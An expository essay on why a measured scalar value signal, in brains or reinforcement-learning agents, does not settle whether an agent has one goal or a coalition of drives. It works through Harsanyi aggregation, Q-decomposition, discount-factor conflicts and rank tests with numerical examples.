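# Why a measured scalar value signal does not settle whether an agent has one goal or many

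## What a value signal is, and four ways an agent can produce one

Animals, people and some computer programs have to choose between options that differ in kind, such as food or water, money now or money later, and a safe move or a risky one. Economists have long described such choices as if the agent gave each option a number and took the highest. Neuroscientists, and more recently researchers who study artificial neural networks, have looked inside agents for that number and often found something like it. A *scalar value signal* is a single measured number per option or state that rises with how much the agent values it. The firing rate of a cell in a monkey's brain can be a scalar value signal if it rises with the amount of juice on offer and with how much the monkey likes that juice. The output of one unit in a trained network can also be one.

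*Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) traces the search for a value signal in the brain to the economic model of choice, which assumes that the decision-maker compares everything on one common scale. Internally consistent choice requires such a scale. If decisions come from the nervous system, the scale ought to be somewhere in it. The discovery of cells that tracked subjective value in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area near the eye sockets, therefore caused a good deal of excitement.

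It is a short step from there to a bigger conclusion: the agent has one number for everything, so there is one thing the agent is after. That step does not follow. The same number can be the sum of several drives pulling in different directions, or a record of which part of the agent has just won a contest. The reverse inference fails too, because an agent with one goal can carry many value signals, or none at the moment of choice. (Whether brains use a common scale at all is a separate dispute, fought mostly over recordings from the frontal cortex.)

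### Rewards, evaluators and goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a *reward*, which is just a number. Its task is to find a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, that accumulates as much reward as possible. Many such agents work by estimating *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards:

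Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The max selects the best action available in s′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so if γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 two steps away counts for 2 now. The agent learns from its *prediction error*, which is the value it got minus the value it expected. If it expected 5 and got 7, the error is +2 and the estimate goes up.

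A reward and a Q-value are both single numbers, so they are easy to confuse in a recording. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, use "value" only for the worth of a single item or outcome, which is closer to a reward than to a Q-value. Under the broad definition above, a cell that tracks the worth of the juice and one that tracks the worth of everything likely to follow from pressing a lever would both count as scalar value signals, even though they have different functions.

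Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, and someone, usually the designer, decides what earns it. An animal has no such designer, so its standards have to come from inside. An *evaluator* is a part of an agent that scores options by its own standard. A *drive* is an evaluator tied to one need, such as hunger or thirst, and its strength varies with that need. The idea of a drive goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) restates it, describing a need as a deviation of the body from its best internal state and a drive as what links the need to behavior that would fix it. An agent with several evaluators also needs a *comparator*, the stage that turns their outputs into one choice. Some papers call it an arbitrator.

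A *goal* is a standard of success. A *single-goal agent* makes all its choices by one such standard. A *coalition of drives* is an agent whose choices come from several evaluators that an experimenter could change or remove separately.

### Three levels of description

A recording and a claim about goals belong to different levels of explanation. This distinction is usually drawn using the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who held that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers what the system represents and the steps that transform those representations. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr and Poggio (1976) had earlier described four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural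 Circuitry*, listing mechanisms and hardware separately, and called the levels "nearly independent."

An electrode measures a firing rate, which belongs to the hardware level. Calling that rate "value" is already a hypothesis about the procedure, that the rate represents an option's worth and later steps use it that way. "The agent has one goal" is a claim about what the whole procedure is for, which is Marr's top level. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* quotes his question for that level, which begins "What is the goal of the computation."

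Inferring an agent's goal from a neural recording takes two steps, from hardware to procedure and from procedure to goal, and either can fail. The first can fail because, as Hayden and Niv point out, attention, action plans and the vigor of a movement also rise and fall with value, so a cell could be tracking any of them. Even if the cell does carry value, the second can fail because quite different procedures would produce the same signal in that cell.

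*Computational Psychiatry* points out, however, that constraints at one level affect the others. For example, if a calculation is too demanding for neurons to carry out, the brain has to use an approximation. A value signal is therefore evidence about an agent's goals, though weaker evidence than it appears to be.

### Four architectures

The simplest agent that produces one number per option has a single standard of success. For example, a program whose only reward is points in a game learns Q-values in points. This program has one goal, but you can't tell that from its Q-values alone, because they would look the same if it had several.

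Another kind of agent has several needs and merges them into one reward before any learning takes place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked this out for bodily needs. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the levels of the body's regulated variables, such as glucose and water, and let each have an ideal level, or set point, h*. The distance of the whole body from its ideal is

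D = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D. Take n = 4 and m = 2. A rat is 3 units short of food and has all the water it needs, so D is the square root of 3⁴, which is 9. One unit of food brings the shortfall to 2 and D to 4, and the reward is 5. Now make the same rat 2 units short of water as well. D starts at √(81 + 16), about 9.85, and ends at √(16 + 16), about 5.66. The same mouthful is now worth only 4.19. Thirst has made food less rewarding, and Yoshida and colleagues note that experimenters have seen this kind of competition between needs in real behavior.

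Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that discounts the future and maximizes this reward also minimizes its discounted total deviation from the set points. There is one objective, bodily stability, with several needs inside it. (They use the word "drive" for D, the total across all needs, whereas a drive in the sense defined above belongs to a single need.)

An agent can also learn about each need separately and combine the results only when it acts. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built agents out of subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learning process. Each subagent sends its Q-values for the available actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. An observer who recorded only the arbitrator would see one number per action, as in the merged agent. Whether such a sum amounts to a single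 objective is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how the subagents learn.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the merged and summed designs. Its simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each of which raised one internal level that fell over time. One agent was a single neural network that learned Q-values from the merged reward, with n = 4 and m = 2 as in the rat example. The other had four smaller networks, one per need, each with its own reward, and chose actions by summing their Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, against a set point of 5. The merged agent lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the summed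 agent continued to regulate them.

The formula for D already accounts for part of this. A level stuck 15 units off adds 15⁴, or 50,625, under the square root. Cutting another need's shortfall from 2 to 1 then earns a reward of about 0.03, compared with 3 when nothing else is wrong. The single network also had to handle an input it had never seen, but so did the four small networks, since each received all four levels.

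Other agents never give an option a total value. Hayden and Niv describe an apartment hunter who compares the candidates on price alone and stops if that produces a winner, or who compares them on each feature in turn and takes the one that wins most often. Counting the wins gives each option a number, but that number depends on which options are being compared. The same apartment might win on two of three features against one rival and on only one of three against another.

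Their other example is a bee swarm looking for a home. Sites differ along roughly 20 dimensions. A scout assesses three or four of these, rather inaccurately, and returns to signal how good the site seemed. Support for the competing sites then builds up, and positive feedback largely determines which one wins. Counting the bees that support each site would give one number per site, loosely related to its quality, even though no bee or part of the swarm had calculated that quality.

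Evaluators can also take turns controlling the agent's choices, with the hunger evaluator in control while hunger is strongest and the thirst evaluator in control after that. The recorded number is then the output of whichever evaluator is in control. Stott and Redish raise the related possibility that the brain has several decision systems, which operate on different occasions.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) objects that shortcuts like those used in apartment hunting depend on value more than they seem to. Comparing prices still requires a value for each price, and people appear to choose their shortcuts by how well they have worked before. That may well be right, but the count of wins at the end of the comparison would still be a record of the outcome, and nobody could infer a single standard of success from it.

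### One reading, three agents

Suppose an option, say a slice of melon, produces a reading of 8 in three agents. One has a single evaluator. The other two each have a hunger evaluator and a thirst evaluator and add the scores.

| Agent | Where the 8 comes from | Reading with hunger removed |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 8 | 8 |
| Mostly hungry | hunger 5, thirst 3 | 3 |
| Mostly thirsty | hunger 2, thirst 6 | 6 |

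Before the removal, the agents can't be told apart by the reading, or by their choices if their totals match for every option. Recording more totals doesn't help, because each new option adds one equation and two unknowns. Ten options give ten sums but leave twenty shares to find. Removing hunger supplies the other ten equations, assuming that the thirst evaluator goes on as before. If its output increased to compensate, or if the agent rescaled its totals, the 3 would no longer be thirst's original share.

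Removing an animal's hunger by feeding it is different from removing its hunger evaluator. The merged agent has no hunger evaluator, but its reading still changes when it eats because the food shortfall is one of the terms in D. The change can even be in an unexpected direction. For a rat 3 units short of water and 2 short of food, a unit of water is worth 4.19, but once the rat has eaten its fill, the same unit is worth 5. A change in the reading after a meal therefore shows that hunger affects the number, but not whether hunger has its own evaluator.

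### Criteria for more than one evaluator

Four things count in favor of a coalition of evaluators: an experimenter can strengthen or weaken one evaluator without changing the others, each evaluator learns from its own errors, removing one leaves the rest working, and the evaluators score the options differently.

Turning one up or down is the weakest of these tests, because a merged agent's needs also vary one at a time. Separate learning is harder for a merged agent to imitate, since it has one reward and therefore one prediction error, while each subagent in Russell and Zimdars' design has its own. The grid-world experiment comes close to testing removal, but Dulberg and colleagues froze a need and left its network in place.

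A total can hide disagreement between the values it sums. If a melon gets 5 from hunger and 3 from thirst, and a cucumber gets 2 from hunger and 6 from thirst, both total 8. An observer would call the agent indifferent, even though hunger favors the melon and thirst favors the cucumber. Such conflicts had a visible effect in the grid world, where the summed agent needed almost no random exploration to do as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that whenever one module determined the action, the agent went to places that the other modules' values would not have led it to.

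Disagreement alone does not show that an agent has more than one goal, however. Two forecasters inside a single-goal agent might give different estimates of how much sugar is in the melon. More evidence should bring their estimates closer, whereas evaluators with different standards keep disagreeing even when they have all the facts.

Real agents may well meet some of these criteria and fail others, in which case "one or many?" has no clean answer.

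### How far "goal" is a matter of definition

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "goal" means. The summed agent has one goal if we describe it by what it maximizes, provided the sum does amount to one objective, and several if we describe it by its parts. Both descriptions can be true, at different levels in Marr's scheme. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) similarly describes a bacterium as having one terminal goal, persisting long enough to replicate, and many instrumental ones, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds.

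Reinforcement learning defines goals through the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing one scalar reward. According to Hamidi and Deacon, Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a suitable reward exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms. Completeness, for instance, requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two others does not reverse their order. Having many drives does not by itself violate any of the axioms, because a fixed function such as D can merge them.

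A goal with a hard limit is different, because a single reward may not be able to express it. Suppose an animal tries to get as much food as possible while keeping its daily risk of death at or below 1 percent, and a day of foraging carries a risk of 2 percent. Its best policy is to forage with probability one half. An agent that maximizes the expected total of one reward never needs to randomize like this, because foraging half the time scores midway between always and never foraging, so one of those extremes is at least as good. Most people would call "eat as much as you can within the risk limit" one goal, but under the reward hypothesis it is not a goal that a reward can express. Counting evaluators by the criteria above therefore uses one sense of "goal" among several, and the main advantage of that sense is that an experiment can refute a claim that uses it.

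### Missing signals and multiple signals

An agent can have a single goal and show no value signal when it chooses. Hayden and Niv give the example of an actor-critic agent, which has two parts that both learn from one reward. The critic learns how much reward to expect from each state and computes prediction errors. The actor uses those errors to make some actions more likely and others less, without ever estimating how good any action is. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's weights after training may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

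Hayden and Niv use this to argue against the assumption that brains must compute values to choose. Sripada answers that reward still serves as a common scale while the agent is learning. Both can be right, and on either view the missing signal is not evidence that the agent has many goals. Trained networks can also choose without the value signal that helped them learn. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, one network learned to predict reward and a second made the decisions. Learning was much less reliable without the predictions, but after training the decision network could do the task alone.

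Having several value signals also doesn't show that an agent has several goals. In *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026) recorded from eight linked brain regions while monkeys learned which stimuli led to reward, responding sometimes with an eye movement and sometimes with an arm reach. The patterns of activity that carried value were largely distinct for the two kinds of movement, and much of the value information was lost when the researchers used the patterns from one to decode value in the other. This suggests at least two value signals, but they differed by type of movement, and the monkeys were working for reward with both.

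## When separate evaluators add up to a single objective

An agent with separate evaluators for hunger and thirst can choose exactly as a single-goal agent would, if its comparator combines their scores in the right way. The best-known account of how to combine them comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked how a social observer's preferences should relate to those of the individuals in the society. If we treat the evaluators as the individuals and the whole agent as the observer, Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which several values amount to one objective.

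### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem's first premise is that each evaluator, and the agent as a whole, ranks gambles in line with the expected-utility axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The ranking must satisfy completeness and independence, two of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, and contain no cycles. The last axiom, continuity, requires that if bread is better than melon and melon is better than water, then some gamble between bread and water ranks above melon and another ranks below it. This rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. Anything that ranks gambles this way acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, its *utility*, and ranked gambles by their average utility. The ranking determines these numbers except for their zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

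The second premise, *Pareto indifference*, connects the parts to the whole. Whenever every evaluator is indifferent between two gambles, the whole agent must be indifferent too. It follows, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, that the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The weights are the same for every gamble. Pitis (2023) stresses in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that they are also the same in every state and under every policy.

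Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later authors supplied new proofs. The main idea is that if every evaluator values two gambles equally, the whole must too, so the whole's value can depend only on the list of the evaluators' values. If a coin flip decides between any two gambles, each evaluator's value for the coin flip is halfway between its values for the two gambles, and so is the whole's. Moving halfway between two lists of evaluators' values therefore always moves the whole's value halfway, and the same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum of the evaluators' values plus a constant has this property.

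A comparator that scores each outcome by its worst-served need also violates Harsanyi's premises. Suppose bread is worth 4 to the hunger evaluator and 0 to the thirst evaluator, a drink is worth 0 and 4, and melon is worth 2 to each. The comparator then scores melon 2 and the other two 0. A fair coin flip between bread and the drink is worth 2 on average to each evaluator, so both are indifferent between the flip and melon. But the whole agent prefers melon, because the flip always ends in an outcome that scores 0, and this violates Pareto indifference. The comparator could instead average first and then take the minimum, which gives the flip a 2 and restores Pareto indifference. But the agent would then prefer the flip to either bread or the drink while being indifferent between those two, which violates independence. An animal could still have good reasons not to satisfy Harsanyi's premises,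 since looking after the worst-served need is a sensible way to keep it alive.

A coalition that does satisfy these conditions chooses exactly like a single-goal agent whose standard of success is V, so no set of choices, however large, would reveal the evaluators inside it. Some evaluators might not even affect the choices, because Pareto indifference allows a weight to be zero. It also allows negative weights. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi himself used Pareto indifference. Guaranteeing positive weights requires the stronger premise that the whole prefers one option to another whenever some evaluator does and none prefers the alternative.

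However, an agent can have one objective that is not a weighted sum of separate values for its needs. For example, Keramati and Gutkin's merged agent minimizes the body's distance D from its set points. Take n = 4 and m = 2 as before, and offer a rat two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first leaves it 3 units short of both food and water or short of neither. The second leaves it 3 units short of food alone or 3 units short of water alone. An evaluator that responds only to food is indifferent, because the chance of a food shortage is one half in both gambles. The same is true of an evaluator that responds only to water. But the average distance is about 6.36 in the first gamble (half of √162) and 9 in the second, so the merged agent takes the first. No weighted sum of a food value and a water value can reproduce that choice.

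Real agents would presumably satisfy the Pareto premise only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that small violations do little harm. If the whole never puts x more than ε below y when every evaluator rates x at least as highly as y, then one weighted sum stays within ε/2 of the whole's utility for every option. On a scale from 0 to 10, violations of at most 0.4 would leave a weighted sum accurate to within 0.2. The merged rat's violation is large. Its utilities for the two gambles differ by 2.64 although both evaluators are indifferent between them, so any weighted sum must be wrong by at least 1.32 about one of the gambles.

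### Which scale the values add up on

Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed and called it "primarily a representation theorem." *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) reconstructs his objection that the utilities come from choices between gambles, and the premises don't establish that they measure how well off anyone is. John Weymark added that the theorem gives a simple sum only because of the scale chosen for the utilities. If we replace each utility with an increasing function of itself, the new numbers still rank the options correctly but may no longer add up.

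This matters for recordings too, because a firing rate may not be on the expected-utility scale. Suppose two evaluators give an option utilities of 4 and 9, for a total of 13, and cells fire in proportion to the square root of utility. The evaluators' cells fire at 2 and 3, and the comparator's cell fires at about 3.6. A researcher who added the evaluators' rates would get 5 instead of 3.6, and would wrongly conclude that the comparator does not sum the two utilities.

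Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply to Sen offers a partial remedy. They start from scores whose sum ranks riskless outcomes correctly. They then assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, and that the options vary enough. Under those conditions, the scores must already be on the expected-utility scale. If the sum of recorded values ranked an animal's riskless options correctly, and the animal's choices between gambles met the premises, this argument would justify treating those values as utilities.

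The theorem also assumes that all the evaluators and the whole use the same probabilities, and Pitis notes that it fails if they don't. Evaluators that learn separately can break this condition even when they agree about every fact about their surroundings, because they may predict different next actions by the agent itself.

### When Q-values add and when they don't

In Russell and Zimdars' Q-decomposition, the arbitrator sums the subagents' Q-values. For a fixed policy, this sum is exactly the Q-value for the agent's total reward if that reward is the sum of the subagents' rewards and all the subagents use the same discount factor. This holds because each subagent's Q-value is the expected discounted sum of its own rewards, and those rewards add up to the total reward at every step.

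The trouble starts when the subagents don't take the policy as fixed. For any set of evaluators,

max over a of [ Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) ] ≤ max over a of Q₁(a) + max over a of Q₂(a)

On the left, both evaluators score the same action, while on the right each scores the action it rates highest. If those two actions differ, the agent can't take both.

The way an agent's evaluators learn determines which side of this inequality it falls on. *Q-learning* moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When a subagent does this alone, "best" means best for that subagent. *Sarsa* instead uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Russell and Zimdars showed that subagents using Sarsa lead the agent to the policy that is best for the total reward, while subagents using Q-learning lead it to a worse one. They call the Q-learning mistake the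 illusion of control.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case. An agent stands with food one step to its left and water one step to its right. Reaching either earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can also stay put, which earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Values | Left | Right | Stay |
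|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, assuming control | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Thirst, assuming control | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **1** | **1.8** |
| Hunger, learning from the actual policy | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Thirst, learning from the actual policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **1** | **0.9** |

With Q-learning, hunger's value for staying is 0.9, calculated as if the agent will go left on the next step. Thirst's value is also 0.9, but it is calculated as if the agent will go right. The comparator adds the two, gets 1.8 and chooses to stay. Nothing has changed on the next step, so the agent stays again, and it never eats or drinks. The evaluators do not share probabilities for the next move, since each gives a probability of 1 to a different move.

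The situation resembles that of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. The ass could save itself by tossing a coin, but Laroche and colleagues point out that randomness doesn't help this agent, because staying scores higher than every other option.

The evaluators escape the trap if they learn from the policy the agent actually follows. If the agent starts by always staying, it never gets food or water, so both evaluators learn that staying is worth 0. Left and right still total 1 each, so the agent moves. If the comparator breaks the tie in favor of left, waiting one step now delays the food by one step, so staying is worth 0.9 for hunger. It is worth 0 for thirst because the agent will never get the water. The sum is 0.9, exactly what the agent would earn if it waited once. Going left is still worth 1, so the agent goes left.

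Evaluators that assume control don't always paralyze the agent. It stays put when the discount factor is larger than each reward's share of the total, which for two equal rewards means any discount factor above 0.5. If food is worth 3 and water 1, the threshold is 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.9 the agent still stays, because staying is worth 3.6 and eating is worth 3. If food is worth 10, staying is worth 9.9 and the agent eats. The agent can also get stuck when it has no action that does nothing. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with fruit two steps away in three directions and a wall in the fourth. Every step toward one fruit is a step away from the other two, and for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1, walking into the wall has the highest summed value.

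The same behavior appeared in a larger task, a maze game called Pac-Boy with 75 possible fruit locations, two ghosts and one evaluator per location. When each evaluator computed values as if it would control the agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the agent nearly optimal, but small amounts of noise in the rewards then kept it from detecting distant fruit. Evaluators that learned from the comparator's own policy were nearly optimal at 0.9, and they performed better with noise of a hundred times the variance.

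Laroche and colleagues also proved that evaluators of this last kind reach the best policy for the total reward, provided each one observes the full state. The guarantee doesn't apply to the many designs that split an agent so that each part can ignore most of the state.

To match a single objective, the evaluators' values have to depend on one another. Thirst's value for staying is 0 only because ties go to hunger. If the hunger evaluator is removed and thirst relearns, the same value rises to 0.9. Removing one evaluator therefore changes another's values, even though the two have separate rewards and prediction errors. An experimenter who removes one has to measure the rest before they relearn, or allow for the change. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and hold that such values have meaning only when recombined. That seems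 too strong for a plain sum, since thirst's 0 correctly predicts how much water the agent will get while hunger controls its actions.

### Readings that no policy could earn

In the stay-put case, no policy can earn more than 1 because the first item ends the episode, so a reading of 1.8 cannot be a correct forecast of what the agent will get. A single evaluator that had finished learning would not produce such a reading, but separate evaluators that assume control produce one whenever they disagree about the best action. An observer who can see only the comparator can therefore look for impossible readings as a sign of separate evaluators.

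The observer can spot an error in the sum without knowing how firing rates convert into reward. Staying put earns nothing and only delays what comes next, so it can't be better than the best of the other actions. If the reading for staying is higher than the readings for both left and right, the sum is wrong.

Overestimation could also have other causes. An agent that is still learning may overestimate any value. Fatemi and Tavakoli also describe how a single evaluator can overestimate permanently if it learns values on a curved scale and converts them back. Suppose a reward is either 1 or 3 with equal chances, and the evaluator averages the squares. It gets 5 and takes the square root, about 2.24. The true average is 2, so its estimate stays about 0.24 too high. This error comes from averaging over random outcomes, so it disappears when each action always has the same result, as in the stay-put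 case. A good test would therefore use a setting without chance and look for overestimation where hunger and thirst favor different actions.

A possible reading doesn't show that the agent has only one evaluator, because separate evaluators can also produce correct sums. They do so if they learn from the actual policy. They also do so if they expect the agent to act at random from then on, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which isn't generally true of maxima. Evaluators that expect random action would give staying about 0.86 here, but an agent guided by them can do badly in dangerous places, where random moves often end in disaster. Laroche and colleagues also proved that the agent can't get stuck if no evaluator ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn, as when an agent schedules independent jobs.

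Separate evaluators need not have separate goals. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, rewards range from 10 points to 5,000, which makes learning harder. Fatemi and Tavakoli suggest splitting such a reward by size. For rewards up to 100, one channel takes those up to 1, a second takes those between 1 and 10 and divides them by 10, and a third takes the rest and divides them by 100. The agent then reverses this scaling on the channels' values and adds them. Each channel has its own reward and its own prediction error, and an engineer could delete any one of them, so by the criteria for a coalition this agent has three evaluators, but its only goal is a high score.

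### Evaluators with different discount factors

So far all the evaluators have shared a discount factor, but there is no obvious reason why an agent's evaluators should. Pitis uses a model of procrastination to show what can happen when they don't. An agent either works or plays each day. One evaluator receives 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other receives 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9, since the benefits of work come late and a day's delay hardly matters. The agent adds the two values, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

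| Plan | Value to play | Value to work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. When tomorrow comes, it faces the same four plans with the same values. It plays again that day and every day after, so it ends up with the worst plan of the four.

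Playing tomorrow as well is a slight loss when judged today, because it adds 0.25 to play's value and takes 0.27 from work's. It is a gain when judged tomorrow, because it then adds 0.5 and takes 0.3. The total reverses because play's value shrinks faster with delay than work's does, even though neither evaluator has changed its ranking.

Learning from the policy actually followed helped the agent between the food and the water, but it makes no difference here. If the agent plays every day, the work evaluator values a single day of work followed by more play at 0.3, and the play evaluator values it at 0.5. The total of 0.8 is less than the 1.00 for continuing to play, so the evaluators' values support playing every day. Working every day doesn't last, because a day off is then worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for continuing to work.

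Pitis proved that this does not depend on the particular numbers used. If the parts are free to have different discount factors, no whole can meet all of the following conditions. The whole and its parts must obey the expected-utility axioms, the whole must satisfy Pareto indifference, and every part must have some influence. *Dynamic consistency* must hold, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches the ranking the agent will have tomorrow. All the preferences must also have the *Markov* property, which means that they depend on the current state and not on how the agent got there.

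The core of the proof takes only a few lines. By Harsanyi's theorem, tomorrow's total is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Seen from today, each part shrinks tomorrow's value by its own discount factor, which gives

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

A consistent whole has to shrink tomorrow's total by a single factor γ, which gives

γw₁V₁ + γw₂V₂

These can match for every plan only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, so both discount factors must equal γ unless one of the weights is zero.

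We would therefore expect a coalition with unequal discount factors to put off work, but putting off work doesn't prove that an agent is a coalition, because a single evaluator with hyperbolic discounting can reverse its preferences in the same way.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each evaluator's weight by that evaluator's discount factor. The procrastinator starts with a weight of 1 for each evaluator and plays. On the second day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play would add 0.25 and subtract 0.27, so the agent works. It continues to work because play's weight keeps falling relative to work's. After ten days, play's weight is less than a third of 1 percent of work's.

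The agent is now consistent, but only because it follows the preferences it had on the first day on every later day. Pitis regards this as a drawback for an agent meant to act for many years or for several generations of people. One compromise resets the weights every N steps, so the agent plays once every N days. Another lets the weights drift back toward their starting values.

### Counting components in a table of values

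A drive's strength varies with its need, so a coalition of drives won't usually have fixed weights either. Suppose the next simplest thing, that each evaluator's scores for the options stay the same while its weight changes with the animal's needs. The total value of an option in a given need state is then

V(option, state) = w₁(state) · v₁(option) + w₂(state) · v₂(option)

Suppose bread scores 4 for food and 0 for water, melon scores 2 and 3, and a drink scores 0 and 5. When the animal is only hungry, food has weight 2 and water has weight 1. When it is only thirsty, the weights are 1 and 2. When it is hungry and thirsty, both weights are 2.

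| Option | Hungry | Thirsty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Melon | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Drink | 5 | 10 | 10 |

An observer who has only this table can still learn something from its *rank*, the smallest number of columns from which you can build all the others by scaling and adding. The rank here is 2, and the third column is two thirds of the sum of the first two. One component can't be enough, because every column would then be a multiple of every other, and the ratio of bread's value to a drink's would never change. In the table, bread is worth more than a drink when the animal is hungry and less than half as much when it is thirsty.

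The rank of such a table is never greater than the number of separately weighted components, because every column is a weighted sum of the same few lists of scores. An observer can therefore test whether two components explain the table. If they do, the first two columns and the readings for bread and the drink in the third imply that melon must read 10 when the animal is both hungry and thirsty. If it reads 12, the rank is 3, and two components of this kind can't explain the table. Economists have a related rank test for how many people's preferences influence a household's spending.

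The rank can be smaller than the number of components. If hunger and thirst always rose and fell together, their weights would stay in proportion and the table would have rank 1. Constant weights also give a table of rank 1, so a coalition that meets Harsanyi's conditions does so no matter how many evaluators it contains. The rank also doesn't identify the components. In the example, "food plus water" and "food minus water" would fit just as well as food and water.

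A high rank doesn't rule out a single objective. Suppose the merged agent has three possible need states: 3 units short of food and 1 of water, 2 short of each, and 1 short of food and 3 of water. In each state, we offer it one unit of food, one of water, or one of each.

| Option | Short 3 food, 1 water | Short 2 of each | Short 1 food, 3 water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.93 | 1.53 | 0.06 |
| Water | 0.06 | 1.53 | 4.93 |
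| One of each | 5.06 | 4.24 | 5.06 |

This agent has two needs, one objective and a table of rank 3. In the middle column, the two units together are worth 4.24, more than the 3.07 they are worth separately, because D does not treat the needs additively. A rank above 2 would therefore be evidence against two additive drives, but it would be consistent with either a larger coalition or a merged objective.

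Weymark's point about scales applies here too. If a single evaluator gives two options values of 1 and 2 in one state and 2 and 4 in another, the table of values has rank 1. If a cell fires in proportion to the base-2 logarithm of those values, the readings are 0 and 1 in the first state and 1 and 2 in the second. That table has rank 2, and the second component comes entirely from the cell's logarithmic response. Noise also raises the rank, so for real recordings the useful measure is the smallest number of components that explains the table to within the noise.

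### Writing the weights into the state

One could object that none of this counting matters, because we can treat the need state as part of the option. "Melon when thirsty" and "melon when hungry" become different outcomes, and the table of values becomes one utility function with an entry for each. The weights no longer shift, and the agent maximizes that one function. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a single reward can absorb changing weights in this way, but not that it can absorb a hard limit, such as the cap on an animal's risk of death.

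The objection is mathematically right about any table like the ones above, but a larger function can be written for every table, even one filled with random numbers, so being able to write one isn't evidence that an agent has one goal. Sometimes the larger function is also the better description, as it is for the merged agent, which computes one number from all its needs at once.

The single utility function also makes fewer predictions. With ten options and ten need states, it has 100 entries, and measuring 99 of them does not determine the last. Two components need ten scores and ten weights each, 40 numbers in all, but four of those are redundant because different scores and weights can give the same 100 entries. So 36 numbers fix the other 64. Someone who prefers the single function can recover those predictions by requiring it to have rank 2, but this is equivalent to assuming the two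 components. The two-component description also predicts what will be left after damage to the hunger evaluator, which the single function does not.

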